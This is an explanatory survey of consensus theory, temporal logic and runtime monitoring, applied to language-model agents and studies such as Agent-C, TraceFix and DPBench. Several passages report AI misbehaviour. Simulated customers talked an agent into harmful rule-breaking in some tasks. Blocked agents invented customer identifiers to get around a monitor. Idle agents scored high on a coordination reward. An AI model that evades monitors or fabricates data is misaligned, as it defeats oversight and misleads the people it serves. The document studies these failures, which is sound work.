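An irrevocable strategy binds the agent forever, but most commitments don't require that. Other logics give the person writing the formula more control. *Alternating-time temporal logic with explicit strategies* (2007) adds names for strategies, so different parts of a formula can refer to the same one. The resulting logic can express some properties that even ATL* cannot, yet deciding whether a formula can be true is no more complex than for ATL. In logics with strategy contexts, chosen strategies stay in force until the formula replaces or drops them. Berthon and colleagues show that checking ATL* with such contexts is also decidable when the agents' information is hierarchical in the way the formula requires.

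## Can a group of agents be guaranteed both correct agreement and progress?

Suppose couriers A, B and C have to choose between two routes, 0 and 1. Each starts with a preference, they can communicate only by message, and a decision is final. Computer scientists call this the consensus problem. A solution must have three properties:

- **Agreement:** No two couriers decide on different routes.
- **Validity:** A courier decides only on a route that at least one of them preferred at the start.
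- **Termination:** Every courier that keeps working eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties. A prefix is bad once two couriers have decided on different routes or one has decided on a route that nobody preferred. Termination is a liveness property. Couriers who never decide violate it but still satisfy agreement and validity.

If nothing can fail, the problem is easy. All three send their preferences to each other, wait for the full list, and take the lowest number on it. But if B breaks down before sending anything, A and C wait forever. Suppose they instead decide as soon as they have two preferences, including their own, and only A prefers route 0. A then decides on 0, while C, which has received only B's preference, decides on 1.

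### One possible crash is enough

No cleverer protocol escapes this dilemma, as Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The processes are deterministic, so a process's state and the message it receives determine what it does next.
- The system is asynchronous, which means that there is no limit on how slow a process or a message can be. The processes have no synchronized clocks, so they cannot use time-outs.
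- The network delivers every message exactly once and uncorrupted, though perhaps late and out of order.
- At most one process may crash, meaning that it stops for good. The others cannot tell a crashed process from a slow one.

The theorem applies even to a weak form of agreement, in which both decisions must be possible, no two processes may decide differently, and at least one process must eventually decide. Every protocol that meets the first two conditions has a run, allowed by the assumptions, in which no process ever decides.

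The proof calls a state bivalent if both decisions are still possible from it. Suppose that some protocol did always reach a decision.

1. **Some initial state is bivalent.** Write the preferences of A, B and C in order and consider the starts 000, 001, 011 and 111. Validity forces decision 0 from 000 and decision 1 from 111. If no start were bivalent, two neighbours in this list would lead to different decisions, for example 001 to 0 and 011 to 1. These differ only in B's preference. If B crashes before doing anything, A and C cannot tell the two starts apart and must decide the same way in both, so one of the starts allows both decisions after all.
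2. **Any waiting message can arrive without settling the decision.** Take a bivalent state and a message on its way to A. Suppose that A's receipt of it always settled the decision, as 0 at some moments and as 1 at others. Then there would be two states, one step apart, such that receipt settles it as 0 in the earlier state and as 1 in the later one. If the step between them belongs to B or C, it can equally well come after A's receipt, so a decision already settled as 0 would turn into 1. If the step belongs to A, let A pause in the earlier state. The others must decide without A, which might have crashed. But A may only be slow, and its next steps could still settle the decision either way, which contradicts what the others decided.
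3. **Indecision can go on forever.** A scheduler serves the processes in rotation. For each one it picks an order of steps in which that process's oldest message arrives and the state is still bivalent, and then it moves on to the next.

In the run that this scheduler produces, every process takes infinitely many steps and receives all its messages, so the run is fair and nobody has crashed. The processes still never decide, because any one of them might crash and the others must be ready to decide without it. A decision remains reachable from every state of the run, but it never happens. AG EF docked(A) differs from the service requirement in the same way, since it requires only that docking always remain possible, not that it eventually happen.

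The theorem shows that an endless run is possible but doesn't show that one is likely. Fischer and colleagues say that it does not rule out solutions in practice, and they give a protocol that works if a majority of processes are alive at the start and no process crashes later. According to the survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, researchers have since got around the theorem by adding randomness, timing assumptions, failure detectors (which report suspected crashes) or stronger means of synchronization.

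### Safe always, live when messages arrive in time

Adding a time-out is difficult because, if it is too short, every process may soon regard all the others as dead. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied networks that fall between fully predictable and fully asynchronous. In one version, message delay has a limit, but the limit is unknown. In another, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown moment, called the global stabilization time.

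Under the second version, a protocol must be safe even if the network never stabilizes, and only termination may depend on timing. Suppose a protocol solves consensus whenever the network eventually stabilizes, but can produce two conflicting decisions before it does. The conflict would occur at some finite point, and the network could stabilize afterwards. That run would violate agreement even though the network eventually stabilized, contradicting the assumption. The limit only has to hold long enough for the processes to decide.

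Weaker timing assumptions reduce the number of failures a protocol can survive. If message delays and processing speeds have known limits that always hold, consensus is possible however many processes crash. If the limit on message delays is unknown or holds only eventually, a form of partial synchrony, tolerating t crashes takes at least 2t + 1 processes. If a protocol had to work with only half its processes running, a temporary network split down the middle could lead each half to assume the other had crashed and decide alone, possibly on a different value. Tolerating t Byzantine processes, which may behave arbitrarily, even maliciously, takes at least 3t + 1 processes.

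The Paxos protocol divides its guarantees in the same way. Lamport (2001), in *Paxos Made Simple*, describes it in terms of proposers, who suggest values, and acceptors, who vote on them:

1. A proposer picks a number n and asks a majority of the acceptors to promise not to accept any proposal numbered below n. Each one also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far.
2. When a majority has answered, the proposer asks acceptors to accept a proposal numbered n. It must use the value of the highest-numbered proposal they reported, or any value if they reported none. An acceptor accepts unless it has meanwhile answered a request with a higher number.

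The group chooses a value when a majority accepts the same proposal. Any two majorities share a member, so a later proposer always learns of a value the group may already have chosen and must propose it again. This keeps the protocol safe regardless of timing.

Progress is not guaranteed, because two proposers can block each other forever. Proposer P can collect promises for number 1, after which proposer Q collects promises for number 2, so the acceptors refuse P's proposal. P then collects promises for number 3, the acceptors refuse Q's proposal, and the cycle repeats. The remedy for this livelock is to elect a single proposer. Lamport notes that the impossibility theorem implies a reliable election needs either randomness or real time, such as time-outs. If the election fails and two proposers both act as the winner, they can delay a choice but cannot cause conflicting choices.

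### Letting the processes flip coins

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, keeps the network fully asynchronous and gives up determinism instead. Suppose that at most t of N processes crash, and t is less than half of N. In every round, each process does the following:

1. It sends its current value to everyone and waits for N − t values. If more than N/2 of them are the same value v, it sends everyone a vote for v. Otherwise it sends a blank vote.
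2. It waits for N − t votes. If more than t are for v, it decides v. If at least one is for v, it adopts v for the next round. If all are blank, it flips a coin to get a new value.

Votes for both 0 and 1 cannot occur in the same round, because each value would need the support of more than half the processes. If a process decides v, it has seen more than t votes for v. Every other process misses at most t votes, so it sees at least one vote for v and adopts v. All the processes then decide v in the next round.

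If nobody decides, the coins may still match by chance. Three coins all match with probability 1/4, but ten match with probability 1/512, so the expected number of rounds can grow exponentially with N. The endless run is still possible, but it has probability zero, even against a scheduler with complete information about the system so far. Assuming probabilities is justified here because the coin is part of the protocol, whereas it was doubtful for couriers who make their own choices. The argument for correctness is less simple than the protocol suggests. Aguilera and Toueg published *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* in 2012, 29 years after the protocol.

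### Do language-model agents agree without a protocol?

Groups of language-model agents often have to settle on one plan or answer, and many developers let them talk until they agree. Two classical assumptions fit such groups badly. The first is that a decision is final, as the consensus problem requires. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents keep revising their answers, so a majority at one moment may not last. The second is that suitable time-outs can be chosen, which is hard when models differ widely in speed. On mathematics competition problems, the slowest model in that paper took 370.6 seconds and the fastest 5.8.

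*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, March 2026) describes an experiment that removed the timing problem by running the agents in synchronized rounds. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round it proposed a number, gave a reason that all the others could read, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as valid consensus if all honest agents then had the same number and that number was one of the starting numbers. The agents had no stake in which number won.

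In 600 runs without malicious agents, only 41.6 percent ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4 percent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 percent for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The rate fell from 46.6 percent with 4 agents to 33.3 percent with 16. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 75.4 percent of runs when the prompt did not mention possible malicious agents and in 59.1 percent when it did.

The impossibility theorem does not explain these failures, because the rounds were synchronized and no agent crashed. Under those conditions, a program of a few lines would have produced agreement in two rounds by having each agent announce its starting number and then switch to the lowest one announced.

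Most failures were time-outs, which Berdoz and colleagues describe as a loss of liveness. Strictly speaking, though, a run that is undecided after 50 rounds violates a safety property, "agreement within 50 rounds". The agents might have agreed in round 51, and no finite experiment can show that they never would. A run may also time out because agents that already share a number keep voting to continue.

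When one to four malicious agents joined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents, valid consensus became even rarer, but runs seldom stopped with a wrong result. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because runs that never stopped also count as avoiding a wrong result. Each setting had only 25 runs, and the malicious agents had to send everyone the same message, so they were easier to withstand than true Byzantine agents.

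In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested in June whether a classical filtering technique helps agents agree. They used 15 honest agents based on Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and added malicious agents that pushed towards the ends of the range. In classical theory, a correct algorithm exists for up to seven malicious agents in such a group, but the honest agents often failed with fewer. The researchers then added a filter that removes the highest and lowest proposals before an agent sees the rest. It removes as many proposals at each end as there are malicious agents. The filter raised agreement to about 100 percent when every agent could hear every other. On a sparser network, the honest agents already did well without the filter, and it added little.

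Even without malicious agents, removing the six highest and six lowest proposals raised agreement from 60 to 100 percent, although each setting had only 10 trials. The filter seems to help by narrowing the range of numbers the agents choose from. But this does not guarantee correct agreement. The theorems behind such filters assume that each agent then applies a fixed update rule, whereas here a language model chose the next number. A cleverer adversary could also evade the filter by proposing numbers inside the honest range. And success meant only that all honest agents held the same number at the end, even if none had started with it.

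A protocol around the agents can provide firmer guarantees. The one in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) always ends in "commit" or "abort" within one round of communication after the network stabilizes. It guarantees a commit only if the group that has to sign includes enough honest agents. An abort satisfies termination but leaves the agents without a joint decision.

### Philosophers who wait for forks

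Progress can also fail when agents compete for resources. In Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, each holds one fork and waits for the other. The benchmark *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, February 2026) tested this problem on groups of five agents that ran on the same model and could not send messages. The table shows how often the groups deadlocked.

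| Model | All act at once | One acts at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% |

Random choice did best because it breaks the symmetry between identical agents, which otherwise reason identically and make the same move at the same time. The coin flips in Ben-Or's algorithm work for the same reason. With only 20 or 30 episodes per cell, however, the ranking is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 11 to 47 percent and overlaps the one for random choice.

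*DPBench* counts two kinds of failure as "deadlock". The first is a safety violation, in which the philosophers reach a state where every fork is taken and nobody has two, although they could still put their forks down. The second is a missed deadline, in which they fail to finish the required meals within 30 steps. Claude Opus 4.5's 60 percent deadlock rate consists largely of missed deadlines, because its agents spent about 36 percent of their moves waiting.

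Small changes to the rules eliminated deadlock for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each move barely helped, leaving the deadlock rate at 86.7 percent, but three rounds reduced it to zero. Adding a paragraph that told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left also reduced it to zero. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents coordinate. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they tested the messages and extra instructions on only one model, and the table shows large differences between models under identical rules.

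In June, the same researchers showed that agents can score well without making progress. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) used a reward that gives 1 point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, with deductions for uneven meals and idling. Five agents based on Mistral-Small 24B scored 0.827 on average over 30 episodes without eating a single meal. GPT-5.4's agents did eat, but scored only 0.454 because they deadlocked in about half their episodes. Another model's output contained no commands that the software could read, so its agents did nothing and still scored 1.0, the full bonus for avoiding deadlock. The reward mostly measures a safety property, which agents can reliably satisfy by doing nothing. Episodes lasted five rounds and a first meal takes at least three turns, so the experiment measures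 early progress rather than whether the agents would ever eat.

### Results from newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of these experiments on models from late 2026. The closest study is Gao's *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026), which tested the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families in October. Each agent knew part of the facts, and the agents had ten rounds to estimate how many workers a site needed. A group succeeded if its members' estimates were close to one another and their median was close to the right answer.

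When four agents only had to combine their facts and could explain their estimates, all three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 each succeeded in 40 of 40 runs. When the agents could exchange only numbers, no model succeeded in more than 8 of 40. In a harder task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 runs with explanations, but the GPT-5.6 models succeeded in only 2 to 5. Many groups had an accurate median even though their members still disagreed. However, Gao never asked the agents to agree and told them that the median would count, so they had little reason to resolve their disagreements.

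Newer models also struggle to coordinate when they cannot talk beforehand. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026), one agent saw a cat or a dog and had to help a partner guess which it was. The agent could switch on a light for free, although the two had never agreed on what the light meant, or pay to show the partner the animal. Paying guaranteed a moderate reward and was the best choice, but many models used the light and described their own interpretation of it as the natural one. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pay more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving all agents the same written principles of coordination led them to pay consistently.

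A system can also let the agents try to agree and use ordinary code to settle any remaining conflicts. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that wanted the same goal each judged separately who should have it, and a random draw settled any conflict they could not resolve. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90 percent of conflicts in the first round. With the two Llama models, they agreed on only 71 and 61 percent, and needed the draw for 9 and 16 percent of their conflicts.

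## What can be checked while agents run, and what has been shown for language-model agents?

A model checker examines every run of a model before the system starts, while a monitor checks the real system's current run as it happens. A monitor needs no model, so modelling mistakes can't affect its verdicts. But at any moment it has seen only a prefix of the run, and for some requirements no prefix can establish whether the whole run satisfies or violates them.

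### Three verdicts

A monitor for an LTL property gives the verdict "true" if every possible continuation of the prefix satisfies the property, "false" if none does, and "unknown" if only some do. If a monitor logs the couriers in the system where looking at the dock and entering it are separate steps, a cleared courier appears in the log as still waiting.

| Logged state (A, B) | The couriers are never both docked. | A docks at some point. | Whenever A waits, it eventually docks. |
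|---|---|---|---|
| (idle, idle) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| (waiting, idle) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| (waiting, waiting) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| (docked, waiting) | unknown | true | unknown |
| (docked, docked) | false | true | unknown |

The monitor can report a violation of exclusion, because a collision completes a bad prefix, but it can never report that exclusion holds, since the couriers might still collide later. It can report that "A docks at some point" holds once A docks, but it can never report a violation, because A might still dock after any finite wait. It can never reach a verdict on the service requirement in the last column because, whatever the log contains, A might dock after every future wait, or it might wait once more and never dock. The same is true of any requirement that every request eventually be answered.

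Researchers call a property monitorable if, after every prefix, some further events would lead to a verdict of true or false. Exclusion is monitorable and service is not. A monitor can still miss violations of a monitorable property. For example, the combined property "exclusion and service" is monitorable because a collision after any prefix would make it false, but its monitor would never detect that A is waiting forever.

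In practice, engineers replace "eventually" with a deadline, so the monitor can report a wait as soon as it exceeds the deadline. A log of one run also can't show whether A could have docked on another run, or whether B could have learned a secret by comparing runs.

### Stopping a system or editing its actions

A monitor that only reports collisions cannot prevent them. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that check each step before it takes effect and can halt the system. It shows that monitors with no other power can enforce only safety properties.

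The monitor decides whether to halt a run based only on the prefix so far and the step about to happen. If it halts one run, it would therefore halt every other run that begins with the same steps. So every run it rejects has a bad prefix, which makes the set of runs it allows a safety property. The service requirement has no bad prefixes, so such a monitor cannot enforce it.

Halting doesn't enforce every safety property either, because a monitor can block an action such as opening a gate but can't stop a deadline from passing. If a reply is due within k steps and none has come, stopping the system won't produce one.

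Monitors that edit actions can enforce some liveness properties. *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2009) studies monitors that can hold actions back, release them later and insert actions of their own. The delivery requirement, for example, is that once courier A is paid, the parcel is eventually delivered. A monitor can enforce this liveness property by holding the payment in escrow until the parcel arrives. If the parcel never arrives, A is never paid, so the requirement is still satisfied.

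This works because a monitor can delay a payment, but it can't hold back a truck that has already driven into the dock. Inserting actions has a different weakness, since a monitor could satisfy "every request is eventually answered" by automatically refusing every request, without helping anyone.

### When a task has an end

Language-model agents usually work on tasks that end, such as booking a flight, so researchers often treat a task as a finite run. This changes what the temporal operators mean. F p requires p to hold before the run ends, and X p is false in the last state because there is no next one. GF p, which means "infinitely often" on an infinite run, now means only that p holds in the last state. FG p means the same, so the two formulas no longer distinguish docking again and again from staying docked for good.

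The service requirement becomes "no request is still open when the run ends", which a monitor can decide only when the run ends. If the log records the end as an event, "the task never ends with a request still open" is a safety property, because ending too early completes a bad prefix. An agent that never finishes also satisfies this property, so the liveness part of the original requirement is now the requirement that the task eventually end.

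The use of finite runs has also made the term "safety" less strict. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a safety property of an agent's plan as a formula of LTL, CTL or a probabilistic relative of CTL, judged on a finite run. By that definition, "the flight eventually gets booked" could be a safety property. In this literature, "safety" often means that a rule prevents harm, whatever its logical form.

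### Checking each tool call

A language-model agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are commands to outside programs such as a shop's order database. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that checks each call before it runs. Developers write rules about the sequence of calls. A "before" rule might allow the agent to look up an order only after confirming that the customer owns it. An "after" rule might require the agent to close every file it opens.

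When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds the call to the log and uses a logic solver to check whether any finite continuation would satisfy all the rules. If the solver doesn't find one, Agent-C edits the run instead of halting it, by discarding the call and having the model generate another.

Agent-C blocks any attempt to look up an order before confirming the customer's identity, because that call would break a "before" rule irreversibly. When a rule requires the agent to close any file it opens, Agent-C lets it open one, since the agent can still close it later. If the agent ends the session with the file open, Agent-C marks the ending as an error but does not close the file. Kamath and colleagues' theorem guarantees that whole runs comply only if they end without this error.

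The solver also checks only whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule. Suppose that closing a file requires the user's approval. Agent-C lets the agent open the file because the user might approve, but if the user refuses, the agent can no longer finish without breaking a rule. ATL's designers found this kind of possibility, which depends on others cooperating, too weak for their purposes.

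Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The second column of results counts tasks that the agent completed while following the rules.

| Task and model | Followed the rules, alone → with Agent-C | Also completed the task, alone → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
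| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4 percent of these tasks when working alone and in none with Agent-C.

The 100 percent figures largely follow from the design, because Agent-C blocks any action that would break a "before" rule. The completion figures are more informative. Enforcement did not reduce the number of tasks these agents completed, but they still failed more than half of the airline tasks even though they followed every rule.

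Dantas and colleagues describe another study on the same benchmark that had much worse results. Its monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked a step, the agents invented customer identifiers to get around it and got stuck repeating failed attempts. Agent-C may have done better partly because it requests an alternative call, but the other study also used weaker models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and nobody has replicated its figures.

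### Replacing the language model with a choice

A monitor checks the steps an agent actually takes. To check a group of agents before they run, a model checker needs a description of the steps each agent might take. Nobody can write out how a language model would respond to every possible text, so modellers replace the language model with something much simpler.

The usual replacement is a nondeterministic choice. If a reviewing agent may approve a draft or ask for changes, the model allows both at every review. This works well for safety properties, because if no sequence of choices leads to a bad state, it doesn't matter how the language model chooses. The same model is pessimistic for liveness, since it includes a reviewer that always makes the least helpful choice. A fairness assumption would exclude that reviewer, but it is as hard to justify here as it was for the couriers.

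The other option is to estimate the probability of a violation before it happens. ProbGuard, one of the systems in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how likely each next state is, and warns when a violation becomes likely. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent, with 80.4 percent of tasks still completed. Because the estimates are based on the agent's past behaviour, a new prompt or a new version of the language model can make them wrong.

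Neither replacement covers the content of what agents write. A model checker can prove that the editor never publishes before the reviewer has approved, but not that the reviewer was right to approve. The proof also holds only if agents pick from the listed options, and a real agent may skip a step or send a message that the protocol doesn't contain.

### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

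The most complete test of this approach so far is by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, a system presented in May 2026. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, designs the protocol that a group of agents will follow, and a model checker finds its mistakes. The design loop has four steps:

1. From a description of the task, the language model lists the agents, the resources they share, such as locks, and the channels on which each may send messages to another.
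2. It writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles program code. Software translates this into TLA+, Lamport's specification language.
3. The model checker TLC explores every interleaving and every choice, by default with at most three messages waiting in a channel. It checks that no two agents hold the same lock, that the system never deadlocks, and that when all agents have finished, no lock is still held and no message is left unread.
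4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample and revises the agents' steps, and TLC checks again.

In one task, seven agents write a long survey paper. TLC found a deadlock 97 steps into a run. The data analyst had answered one request from each researcher and finished. The reviewer then sent one researcher's section back for changes, and the researcher asked the analyst for new data. The analyst could no longer answer, so the researcher was stuck waiting for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

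Xia and colleagues tried 48 tasks: 16 scenarios, each at three levels of difficulty. TLC verified 30 of the protocols (62.5 percent) on the first attempt and the rest after one to four repairs. Of the 16 easy protocols, 14 passed on the first attempt, compared with only 4 of the 16 hard ones. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks.

All nine tasks that involved only locks passed immediately, including dining philosophers with seven participants. The language model had the philosophers pick up forks in a fixed order, a well-known solution. Agents that had to decide what to do as they went often deadlocked, so having one model plan for all of them in advance evidently helps.

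Some of the proofs behind the perfect final score cover less than what the agents actually do. Five of the repair attempts were made because a check ran out of time, not because it found a violation. These repairs allowed fewer waiting messages or simplified how agents retry failed steps in the model, but left the retries in the simulated task.

### What happened when the agents ran

A verified protocol helps only if the agents follow it. TraceFix copies each agent's verified steps into its prompt, and a monitor rejects any operation on a lock or channel that the protocol doesn't assign to that agent. The monitor does not check whether the agent takes its steps in the right order.

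Xia and colleagues measured the effect of verification on 15 tasks. For each task, they ran a version of the protocol that had passed TLC's check and a version that had failed it, with the same monitor. Across 270 runs, deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1 percent of runs with the failed versions and 14.1 percent with the verified ones. Average completion of the tasks' objectives was 72.6 percent with the failed versions and 82.1 percent with the verified ones. The gain was largest when the researchers injected faults. Verification clearly helped when the failed version contained a deadlock, but results were mixed when that version had failed only because TLC ran out of time.

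About one run in seven still got stuck, even though TLC had proved the protocol free of deadlock. The proof holds for agents that follow the steps in order, and these agents sometimes didn't. TLC had not checked for livelock.

A larger experiment compared four ways of running the agents on all 48 tasks. The table shows 432 runs of each with gpt-5-mini.

| How the agents ran | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
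|---|---|---|
| A mediator performed every lock and message operation for them. | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| A monitor rejected operations outside the protocol. | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| They had the protocol in their prompts but no such monitor. | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| They had only a shared chat room. | 32.6% | 29.3% |

The mediator, the strictest of the four arrangements, had the fewest deadlocks but finished barely half as many tasks as the monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, the mediator could not adapt, so the agents left the remaining objectives undone. About half of its runs were incomplete without counting as deadlocked or livelocked, so comparing the arrangements by deadlocks alone would be misleading.

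With the weaker gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points in the mediator and monitor arrangements and by 30 to 36 in the other two. Xia and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the verified protocol. But the agents without a monitor also had prompts derived from that protocol, so enforcement during the run seems a better explanation.

### Is there a good reason not to check liveness?

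TraceFix checks only safety properties. Xia and colleagues explain that agents' protocols often contain valid loops. For example, a reviewer may keep rejecting a draft forever, so a check that required every run to terminate would reject correct protocols.

That is a good reason not to require termination, but there are other progress requirements, and several of them allow an endlessly critical reviewer.

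| Requirement | Formula | Can it hold if the reviewer rejects forever? |
|---|---|---|
| The task finishes. | F finished | no |
| Every submission gets a verdict. | G(submitted → F verdict) | yes |
| If the rejections stop, the task finishes. | FG ¬rejected → F finished | yes |
| It always remains possible to finish. | AG EF finished | yes |

Checking the second requirement would expose a reviewer that leaves a submission unreviewed indefinitely, and checking the third would expose a protocol that stalls for a reason other than the rejections. Checking the last would catch a livelock that no agent's choice can end, such as two agents passing a task back and forth forever. All of these failures can occur without a deadlock, while some agent can still act.

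The PlusCal processes already include weak fairness, which Xia and colleagues keep by convention and which does not affect their safety checks. Checks of the second and third requirements could use this assumption, although some protocols would need stronger ones. AG EF finished needs no fairness assumption. A program could check it by searching backwards from the finished states through the states that TLC has explored.

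The TraceFix paper also argues that freedom from deadlock already covers the most dangerous failures. The repairs suggest that deadlock is a common failure, but a protocol in which every agent stops immediately, without doing any work, would pass all of TraceFix's checks. A more convincing reason to leave out liveness would be that liveness checks take more time and memory, and some of the hard tasks already strained the safety check.

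### A catalogue of requirements

In October 2025, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, published the opposite kind of work, with many liveness properties and no verification. They describe a host agent that takes a user's request, divides it into subtasks and passes these to other agents or tools. They list 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the life of a subtask, from its creation to its completion or failure. A typical liveness property is that every request eventually gets a response:

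AG(request → AF response).

A typical safety property is that a subtask can be completed only if it was in progress just before:

AG(completed → previously in progress).

Allegrini and colleagues label 12 properties as liveness and 10 as safety, and put the other eight under headings such as completeness and fairness. Under the definitions for trees of possible futures, three of these eight are liveness properties, three are safety properties, and the remaining two require only that some outcome be possible. The totals are then 15 liveness properties and 13 safety properties, an unusual balance for this field.

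They do not report model checking any of the 30. They plan to derive models automatically from programs' code and check those models.

Even a small model would probably reveal problems with these properties. One requires every subtask that the host is dispatching to eventually be in progress, and another makes cancellation permanent, so they conflict if a user can cancel a subtask while the host is dispatching it. A third requires every subtask to eventually reach a final state, which depends on a limit to retries because the host could otherwise keep retrying a failing tool forever. Finally, "it is always possible to reach a state where the host replies" is written as EF response, which requires only that such a state be reachable from the start. Requiring it to be reachable from every state the system can enter would be AG EF response.

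### Gaps in the protocols that connect agents

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, ran a model checker on five protocols that agents already use, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, through which agents delegate tasks to each other. They wrote 11 security principles as invariants in TLA+. For example, an agent may delegate only powers it originally had, and credentials must stop working when their session closes.

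The model checker TLC found 33 violations across the five protocols. Many come from gaps in a protocol's specification rather than breaches of its rules. For example, Agent2Agent's specification sets no limits on what an agent may delegate, so TLC finds a run in which an agent delegates too much. Zheng and Zhang separate these omissions from cases where the software fails to do something the protocol requires.

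They also built five models in which protocols work together, and 20 of the 21 invariants for these models failed. Connecting two systems can create runs that neither had alone. For instance, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol can be carried out through another that doesn't require it.

The findings are preliminary, and the models contain only two or three agents. Each counterexample is valid for its model, but an invariant that held in these models might fail with more agents.

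### How strongly does the field favour safety?

Dantas and colleagues don't count how many of their 38 studies deal with safety and how many with liveness. They do sort seven verification and enforcement systems by the problems these address: the order of actions, private data, tool use, credentials, interactions among agents, and attacks. None of these categories is for guaranteed progress. The survey treats task completion as a success rate measured in experiments, not as a proven property.

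Temporal logic underlies 13 of the 38 studies, more than any other formal method, and it can easily express liveness properties, so the choice of logic doesn't explain the focus on safety. A more likely reason is that runtime monitoring is the most mature part of the field, and monitors can catch violations of safety properties but not of liveness properties. Developers also worry most about irreversible actions, such as a payment to the wrong account, and rules against these are naturally safety properties.

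The survey finds equally little work on what agents can achieve whatever the other agents choose. The two studies it covers that verify groups of agents both merge the group into a single automaton, and neither uses ATL.

The survey's sample of 38 studies is incomplete. Three of its authors screened the results of a repeated search and agreed on 11 relevant studies that were not in the sample. Some of these might address liveness, but the imbalance looks too large for 11 studies to reverse.

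## How is an agent's commitment to its own goal expressed?

Suppose courier A has decided to deliver a parcel and will persist until some stated condition is met. This is a goal commitment, and nobody else has a claim on it. If A has also promised the customer the delivery, it has a social commitment as well, and the customer is the creditor, who could complain or release A from the promise. Either commitment can exist without the other, since A may give up on a delivery it promised or persist with one it never mentioned.

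A goal commitment concerns when A may give up, so its formula must refer to what A believes and wants. The formula F delivered expresses neither kind of commitment, because it is true if the parcel arrives by luck and false if A tries everything and fails.

Most formulas for an agent's commitment to its goal come from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are what it would like, and intentions are what it has decided on and is pursuing. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) points out that BDI can mean a philosophical account of planning, a logic, or a way of organizing data in agent programs. A "belief" in the logic is not quite the same as a "belief" in a program, which matters for verification.

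### The persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), built their theory on the persistent goal. In the notation used here, A has a persistent goal p if

Goal(later p) ∧ Bel(¬p) ∧ (Goal(later p) W (Bel(p) ∨ Bel(G ¬p))).

Bel and Goal refer to A's beliefs and goals, and "later p" means that p is false now but true at some later time. W stands for "unless", the weak form of "until", which does not require the awaited event to happen. So A wants p to come true, believes that it is not true yet, and does not stop wanting it before believing that p is true or never will be.

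Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call such an agent fanatically committed. They also allow a milder version, in which the agent may drop the goal in a third case, when it no longer believes that its reason for having the goal holds. A courier who delivers a parcel only because the customer ordered it can stop when the customer cancels.

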